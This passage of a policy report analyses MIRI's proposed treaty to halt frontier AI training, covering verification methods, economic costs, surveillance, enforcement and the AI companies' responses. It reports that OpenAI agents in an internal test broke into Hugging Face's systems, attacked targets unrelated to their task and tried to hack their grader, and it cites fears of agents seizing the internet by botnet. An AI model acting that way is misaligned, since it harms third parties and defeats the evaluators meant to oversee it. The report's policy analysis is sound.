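Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about how much domestic politics matters. They think hawks can block agreements only because governments cannot safely accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them, so engineers could ease the politics by making inspections less dangerous. If Gallagher is right, opponents would find reasons to doubt any device. The missile treaty supports Coe and Vaynman, while the failure to agree on three or seven visits a year seems to fit Gallagher's view better. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger and less predictable role. Her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that upheaval at home can sometimes make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network.

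Daley's main contribution is to show how the three warnings reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts access. Its rival then has more doubts, which opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it makes both the inspectors and the spies more capable.

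The argument is persuasive, but no AI case supports it yet. Negotiators can sometimes reverse the process, as they did with the missile treaty, where narrower inspections calmed the fear of spying and still gave enough assurance. Daley hopes only to slow the cycle. Experts trusted by both sides could test claims about evasion under conditions agreed beforehand, and publish their conclusions without their methods. They could also test monitoring equipment together before governments commit themselves to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and its methods became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that took two decades. Daley says AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first.

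### Whether the precedents apply

Some specialists doubt that this history is much of a guide. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) calls it an inadequate model. He takes most of his argument from a June 2026 Anthropic report on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic wrote that earlier verification systems took decades to build, that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs, and that anyone who kept going while others paused could inherit the lead. Goldstein adds that Anthropic never mentioned China. He says a global pause is impossible without China and thinks it is unlikely to cooperate.

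The points about time and temptation are strong. The point about hiding is only partly right, because the largest runs need data centers that satellites can see. Goldstein's objection is stronger against copying an old treaty than against learning from old negotiations. Coe and Vaynman's account of why governments refuse inspectors still applies to AI.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody can yet measure in that way whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capabilities, but also a good argument for limiting compute, since chips and electricity can be measured physically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a useful parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls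 the ingredients of weapons much as a cap would control chips, but warns that every such comparison has significant limits.

MIRI relies less on precedent than its long discussion of old treaties might suggest. In the 2025 talk, Scher said the treaties show that states have done similar things before, but not that doing so again would be easy. He pointed out that governments own nuclear weapons whereas companies own most AI, and that a more useful AI system is also more dangerous.

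In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on the most dangerous weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on less dangerous ones, and Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions to this pattern better than danger does. The strongest systems came from pairs of rivals that were equally able to make demands of each other, and agreements among many countries had weaker verification. These findings give some support to the MIRI agreement's choice of a council led by the United States and China.

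The scores came from a two-day research sprint and depend on weights the participants chose, so small differences mean little. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events to be feasible, and deep access to systems and training data to be much harder. MIRI's draft would require inspectors at the chips all the time, at least at first. Wan and colleagues do not discuss MIRI's draft or any other.

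No arms control scholar appears to have published a detailed assessment of any of the three drafts. AI governance researchers have examined verification in the drafts most closely.

### What inspectors could use now

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the verification measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's agreement and a plan by Miotti and colleagues. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that favors an international treaty. They divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known facilities, and finding undeclared chips. Miotti's plan relies mostly on licenses, inspectors and reports of how companies use their computing power. MIRI's uses almost all of the measures, including interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and consolidating chips in monitored buildings.

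They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if the amount of computing that counts as dangerous falls. Scher guessed that only about three factories produce all the main processors, and inspectors could have the power cut at any known facility they could not check.

Verification fails first at finding undeclared chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Intelligence agencies could do better, but MIRI wants to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and Scher himself was unsure whether that was possible for the smaller ones. He also called the checks on banned research one of the plan's weak points. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not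 the legal, commercial and political objections that Coe and Vaynman would expect to be decisive.

The broadest survey of the technology is a working paper from the RAND research organization, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely separate ways to check on large data centers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
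- sensors that measure things such as electricity use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The three verification methods that rely on people could start soon, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices did not exist when they wrote. They considered only rules for thousands of chips running for months, so their optimism does not apply to MIRI's clusters of 16 chips.

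Researchers have since tested a few of the pieces. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on real chips and found that power readings alone are only weak evidence of how much computation took place, though they help more when combined with other checks. The most promising result, on secrecy, comes from a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*. The participants inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on each other's private data, and each saw only the result. This is the nearest thing so far to the sensor at the missile plant. But the parties were cooperating, and Harack warns that the commercial technology behind such checks was not built to resist a great power. A sturdier version would take a few years of research and engineering.

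Complete verification systems for two governments that distrust each other still exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a chip that both sides have to trust, but does not address undeclared data centers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such recorders could feed a joint auditing system. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of such a design, says many parts need extensive work.

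The engineers also need to know what to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can check many rules and others only one, and asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Methods that work for export controls could later be used to verify a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that officials already compare a buyer's declared use of chips with its line of business, and suggests newer checks, such as estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal.

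Some advocates think governments don't need to wait for any of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies to read internal messages and experiment records and question staff. AI companies already keep detailed logs, so the inspections would take little new equipment. They would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that these leak anyway, through job changes, hacking and bribery.

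This answer is fair for trade secrets but poor for military ones. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on cyber operations. A Chinese inspector with access to the company's internal messages might learn about that work, and American inspectors in China might learn about similar work there. The article points out that Americans and Russians spent two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. But the rules limited what inspectors could see, and the United States had rejected its own proposal for inspections anywhere. Human inspectors could probably verify a cap today if both governments were frightened enough to let them in, but the unfinished technology matters a great deal if the governments are only worried.

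Delay does harm even after an agreement begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If countries keep adding computing power during the pause, one that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to react. In Gan's simulation, halving the cost of monitoring moves the deadline to about month 32. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the shrinking time to react supports Forethought's warning about letting chips accumulate under Plan A.

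## Economic cost and the cost of enforcement

If the MIRI agreement took effect today, AI companies could keep selling their existing models but would have to stop building better ones. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be costly, but they put no dollar figure on the losses. It is fairly easy to estimate how much has already been spent on chips and data centers that would lose their purpose. The lost benefits of better AI are probably worth far more, but estimates of them are mostly guesswork.

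### Hardware that would lose its purpose

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of four of the largest buyers: Amazon (about $220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion) and Meta (up to $145 billion). The total, up to about $740 billion, includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out every other company and all of China.

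Most of the hardware would still be useful, because the agreement lets owners run existing models on it. Only the hardware that developers use to make new models is at risk. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending is a rough guide to how they divide it between research and customers. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so about 60 percent went to research. If the other four had a similar split, work on new frontier models took up at most 30 percent of the world's AI computing power.

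| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 capital spending by the four companies | $740 billion | $740 billion |
| Share of AI computing power used by the top five developers | One third (assumed) | One half |
| Share of that used for research and development | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the freed chips that find no other work | One half (assumed) | All |
| Lost investment | $74 billion | $222 billion |

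Even the high estimate is less than 1 percent of annual US GDP, but it covers only one year of purchases. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. Applying the same shares to that spending would add between $41 billion and $123 billion, minus the value the older chips have already lost.

The shares are also out of date. The leading developers have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world, and each extra ten percentage points in their share would raise the high estimate by $44 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it spent in all of 2025. But a company whose sales are growing quickly may now use a larger proportion of its chips to serve customers.

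The cost estimate could be much further off if inspections fail, because the agreement requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The loss would then include chips used only to answer customers' questions, and could approach the full $740 billion.

Most of the loss comes from the ban on research rather than the ceiling on training. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing and 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax, with the rest going to other work such as experiments. At those rates, a ceiling that left research alone would strand between $21 billion and $50 billion of the high estimate, although companies would have less reason to experiment if they could never use the results to train a large model. The 2023 treaty draft has no research ban but would probably cost more than either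 version, because it bans models above 10²⁴ FLOP, including those already in use.

Companies have also promised to buy hardware that nobody has built yet. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. A treaty would save the chips and electricity that these contracts would have consumed, so society would not lose the full sum. But someone would have to decide whether Anthropic still owed the money, and its suppliers may have borrowed against the expected payments.

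Large technology companies would bear much of the loss at first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments might then cover part of the loss. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright or subsidizing electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. They also note that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government seizes private property. An owner who kept the chips but could no longer train on them would have a weaker claim to compensation, and would probably go to court.

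### Benefits given up

IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If better AI would have raised growth by one percentage point, for example, a one-year halt would leave the world more than $1 trillion poorer, and the gap would last until growth caught up. Nobody knows whether the actual effect on growth would be smaller or much larger than one point.

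A temporary halt would delay these benefits rather than destroy them, but people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

The agreement tries to limit the economic damage by allowing research on particular applications, and companies could spend years finding new uses for existing models. IFP sees huge value in spreading existing AI more widely, but it has in mind a targeted and possibly temporary slowdown. Over several decades, businesses would presumably run out of good new uses for 2026 models.

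Users who are happy with today's models would also lose out, because prices would fall more slowly. The price of computing on AI chips falls by about 30 percent a year and the price of running a model by about 98 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Both trends depend heavily on better chips and better algorithms, and MIRI's agreement would restrict research on both.

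MIRI answers that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. If the treaty lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive now.

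The benefits of AI could be on that scale too. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million more deaths. So the treaty is not obviously worthwhile to someone who thinks it would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and who expects great things from AI in medicine. It is clearly worthwhile to someone who thinks it would lower the risk by ten points, or who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent, and the cost of the hardware hardly affects either judgment.

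### Rounding up the chips

The agreement allows 120 days to find and move every cluster above its 16-H100 limit, but in their appendix Scher and colleagues expect this to take about two years. They think authorities could begin monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take the rest of the two years. On the drafters' own schedule, most countries would be in breach four months after the agreement began. Negotiators could easily fix this by writing the stages into the articles.

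Inspectors would be cheap compared with the hardware. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Paying AI researchers to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, would not cost much either. MIRI counts 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies, and paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion a year.

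Police work would be the more expensive part, mainly because of its effect on ordinary businesses. The appendix suggests that authorities go through chip sellers' records, question data center technicians, infiltrate smuggling networks and pose as chip dealers. It also suggests visiting every aluminum smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data center and could hide one. Smuggling is already a problem, and the drafters think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

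### Gaming cards and laptops

Some readers worried that the rules would reach people's own computers. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an H100 is tens to thousands of times better at AI work than a standard consumer processor. Forum critics called this the wrong comparison, because gaming graphics cards are much closer to an H100 and would run into a limit first.

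One of MIRI's drafters, who had helped write the passage, largely accepted the point about graphics cards. The drafter said that some desktop cards sold for AI work come within a factor of three of data center chips on most measures, and expected a treaty to control them. The drafter still thought the comparison with ordinary computers was fair, because it was about the treaty's cost to the public. The world could live without the best consumer graphics cards, but a ban on laptops would be extremely costly or impossible.

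The November 2025 text limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and the limit of 16 H100s corresponds to 1,280 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so 41 of them in one building would exceed the limit. At their launch price of about $2,000 each, they would cost $82,000, about a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. The limit wouldn't affect somebody with one card, or even ten, but a small animation studio or a university laboratory might have to move its machines to a monitored facility and work on them remotely.

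Including gaming cards would be a nuisance, but leaving them out would create a loophole. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some gaming cards can substitute for data center chips, and that US export controls mostly do not cover them.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on phones and computers would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, and concludes that nobody could do this secretly. But Plan A is concerned with frontier models, and MIRI's ceiling is a five-hundredth of a frontier run of late 2025. By the same arithmetic, a run at that ceiling would need 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's devices, or roughly a million. A government might manage this, though a hobbyist could not, and slow connections between the devices would make it very inefficient.

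The essay also reports that the largest training run spread over separate locations reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If that refers to the frontier of late 2025, the run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what MIRI's agreement would allow. It used AI chips, not laptops, but its success shows why the agreement also forbids research on distributed training.

If computers keep improving, a few of them will eventually be enough to exceed any fixed limit on training compute. One forum commenter proposed that expensive AI chips should run only approved software, as iPhones and game consoles do. Another replied that no law requires Apple to do this, and that anyone who dislikes it can buy an unrestricted computer. Plan A would consider taxing consumer hardware or redesigning the chips if production doubled. MIRI would rather stop computers from improving, which would burden chip designers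 instead of laptop owners.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A critic who had advised the US government on chip export controls argued that measures this severe could cause a permanent catastrophe. Whoever controlled the world's AI chips would hold enormous power, and an elected leader with authoritarian ambitions might use it to stay in office for good. The critic thought this danger was probably greater than the one the controls were meant to prevent.

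The critic also rejected the comparison with uranium, which has only two large-scale uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many uses, and after months of looking, the critic had found no technical way to block the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else.

MIRI's agreement requires less than that, at least for now, because inspectors only have to know whether a data center is training a large model, not what its customers are asking. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables without monitoring users. Once existing models can do serious AI research themselves, that will no longer be enough and someone will have to check what people use them for, so the privacy objection gets stronger the longer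 governments delay.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip controls with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and submit to inspections. Those rules have not turned the country into a dictatorship. The essay's guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. The essay also reports that the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check on their customers in January 2026, and that hardly anyone complained.

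The comparison with Xanax regulation is a good defense of registering chips and inspecting data centers. But under MIRI's agreement, governments would also interview researchers, track where they work and punish them for publishing forbidden ideas, and Xanax regulation involves nothing similar. Nuclear secrecy is a closer comparison, though it affected far fewer people outside government.

The drafters respond to the danger of tyranny mainly by arguing that an AI race would concentrate power even more. They also propose limiting the new powers to narrow purposes, making their use transparent and sharing control between countries. Sharing control protects governments better than it protects citizens. China could stop the United States from misusing the joint system against China, but would have no reason to object if an American president used the list of AI researchers to harass political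 opponents. Independent courts and legislatures would have to prevent that, and the agreement does not require a country to have either.

### States that refuse

Another forum critic argued that international law cannot stop a determined government. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after signing a convention that banned such weapons. The critic concluded that a flawed AI treaty would be worse than none, because the most careful companies would stop while the worst governments carried on.

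The examples are weaker evidence against an AI treaty than they seem. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas MIRI's agreement would put them in every large data center. But the nuclear treaty only slowed proliferation, which would not be enough for AI. The world survived India, Pakistan and Israel building nuclear weapons outside that treaty, but Scher and colleagues say that a single superintelligence built by a country outside theirs could be as bad as a full nuclear war.

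Members would therefore begin by trying to keep the hardware away from countries that don't join. They could also stop renting those countries computing power over the internet. These measures might work well against most countries, because so few companies make the equipment. If a country went ahead regardless, members would try sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Sabotage and force would come last, except in an emergency.

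The drafters argue that openly threatening force makes war less likely, because a government that knows what will happen is less inclined to test the threat. They cite the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried such an attack on Russia, and a threat to bomb Russian data centers would be either a bluff or extremely dangerous.

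The wording also makes force easier to justify than "last resort" suggests. The agreement presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A training run just over the limit costs about a million dollars, so in theory a modest company in a country that never signed could give another state grounds for a strike. The strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state would judge that itself. The Executive Council would review that judgment afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Excluding the attacking state from the vote would help.

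Whether the added risk of war is acceptable also depends on how much the treaty would reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks it would cut that risk by five percentage points could reasonably accept a one-point increase in the risk of a major war, but someone who thinks it would cut it by a tenth of a point could not.

Force would also be useless in the most important case, a withdrawal by the United States or China, because neither could safely compel the other to return. The critic is right about those two countries, and the drafters don't really disagree. They are counting on leaders to comply out of fear of superintelligence.

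### What voters have said

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The following month, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

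Neither result shows that people would accept a treaty, though both would encourage a politician who wanted to slow AI down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want safety tests, protection for jobs or better rules for children rather than a treaty. Saying that AI is moving too fast also requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of whether the same person would give up better medical AI for twenty years, let Chinese inspectors into American data centers or support bombing a foreign one.

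The ballot measures involved a real choice, since a town that turns down a data center may lose tax revenue. But according to Capital B, opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that loses a vote can build in the next county, and many of the people who voted against it may use chatbots every day. MIRI's agreement would not give these voters what they asked for, because it lets existing data centers stay open if they stop training large models.

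In a petition from late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers chose to take part, so their number does not measure wider public opinion. A useful survey would measure whether people in both the United States and China would still want the treaty after learning about the inspections, the lost benefits and the possible use of force.

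## How AI developers responded

During 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported slowing AI development, but none endorsed a ceiling on training compute. Anthropic, which made the most detailed proposals, wanted outside inspectors, waiting periods and safety conditions, and it explicitly rejected a pause.

### Anthropic's June report

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. They warn that it may eventually design and build its successors without human help, which they call full recursive self-improvement. Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, but Goldstein thought the report was arguably the more important event.

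Most of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. In one recurring test, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. It averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

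Favaro and Clark thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Favaro and Clark thought the main effect of one company stopping alone would be to put a different company in front.

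The MIRI agreement was more than six months old by then and answered some of these questions. It specifies what developers would have to stop doing, and it gives an Executive Council the final say. Neither the agreement nor Anthropic specifies what evidence would end the halt. Favaro and Clark do not mention the agreement. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification is possible.

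Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic gave few specifics about its proposal. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's promise required nothing of the company at the time, because it depended on verification systems that did not exist. It would still matter to a government considering a treaty, because a leading developer had said it would expect to cooperate with a pause that others could not secretly evade.

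### The employees' letter

In July the public learned that AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test (Fortune, 2026).

Soon afterward, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

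A user named akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signers included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's had signed. Many signers were senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz found that Elon Musk's xAI was the only leading developer conspicuously missing.

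Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. The company believed the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future" and wanted the US government to lead work on how to do it. That same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

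In their comments, the signers disagreed widely about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research was the right thing to control.

Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, made the comment most relevant to a compute cap. She wrote that any framework should be based on measured risk and avoid "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real danger and hold back innovation. MIRI's ceiling is arbitrary in this sense, since its drafters call their numbers best guesses. But nobody can yet measure the risk of an untrained model, whereas inspectors can at least estimate how much computation its training will take. Another signer, Teddy Lee of Anthropic, wrote only that seat belts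 and speed limits save lives. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and they work largely because the police can measure speed.

Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules covered only publicly available models, companies might keep their most advanced systems private and let only a select few use them. A training cap avoids this because it applies whether or not the developer releases the model.

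The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* collected the main objections from outside the AI companies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the signers included people who ran the AI companies and "could just stop." Others suspected the large developers of trying to keep out competitors.

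O'Callahan (2026), who works at Google, answered the charge of bad faith in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people can propose rules that happen to suit their employers. Sinofsky's point applies much more to the chief executives than to the hundreds of engineers who signed, because an engineer can resign but cannot stop the company.

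MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to its mention of developing security measures, which he expected to be futile once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. Mowshowitz found parts of this criticism too harsh and thought the letter's vague wording had helped to attract signatures. That seems likely, since Song would probably not have signed a letter that named a compute cap, and many of the others who wanted only the option of slowing down might not have either.

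### Amodei's call to slow down

In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the frontier developers to agree on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced his post, which had 170 million views by then. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

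On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which badly aligned agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

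He did not think earlier calls for a pause had been right. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, so extra time would have achieved little. He considered current models far more useful to study and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check the companies' safety practices and training methods.
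2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allowed.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right," as reported in *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed by that evening. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

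This was remarkable agreement among rivals, but on something fairly modest. Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, not halting training or technical progress. A company could therefore meet these conditions and still train a model with hundreds of times the compute MIRI's ceiling allows.

Later in the essay, Amodei argued that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them and might eventually dominate democracies militarily.

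This limit is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two he hopes for, since Scher and colleagues put the American lead at only about six months. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China, tightening security at AI companies and stopping foreign companies from distilling American models. If those measures don't add enough time, he needs China to slow down too, so his third step matters much more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

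### Why Amodei rejects a pause

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by the United States alone but much weaker against the MIRI agreement, which would also stop China. To extend it to a joint halt, Amodei would have to show that China would cheat and that inspectors would miss it. Verification is a real obstacle, as Anthropic explained in June, but the company also promised then to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. If it succeeds, a pause will become more feasible, so the verification part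 of the objection may be temporary.

The benefits of AI are a better reason to call a pause undesirable, because a long halt would delay new medicines whether or not China took part. How much weight they deserve depends on whether developers can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Lifland reads the essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and disagrees. Amodei's promise to stop also offers little reassurance unless he explains what evidence would change his mind.

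### Safety conditions instead of a cap

The November essay proposes five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit how quickly they could use new models to build better ones. The fifth principle is pacing. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

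To slow development more generally, Amodei prefers safety conditions to the cap on AI R&D compute that the AI Futures Project favors. Under his approach, a developer could not train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. This suits the aim he set out in September of giving risk prevention time to keep up. A company whose safety work was going well could continue, whereas a cap would slow every company regardless of how careful it was.

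Someone has to decide whether a model's safety has improved enough. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models and thinks this would be better than trusting the companies, but also thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgment calls. MIRI's drafters chose to cap compute to get around a similar problem. If officials waited to test the finished model, a thief could steal it by then, or it could do what OpenAI's agents did during testing.

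The problem is worse between countries. American and Chinese officials would have to agree that a model was safe, and each side would have an interest in calling the other's models dangerous. Carlsmith objects to jointly approving new systems because the two sides might also have to share technical secrets. Safety conditions are therefore a reasonable choice for one country with a trusted regulator, but a crude numerical limit is easier for two rivals to check.

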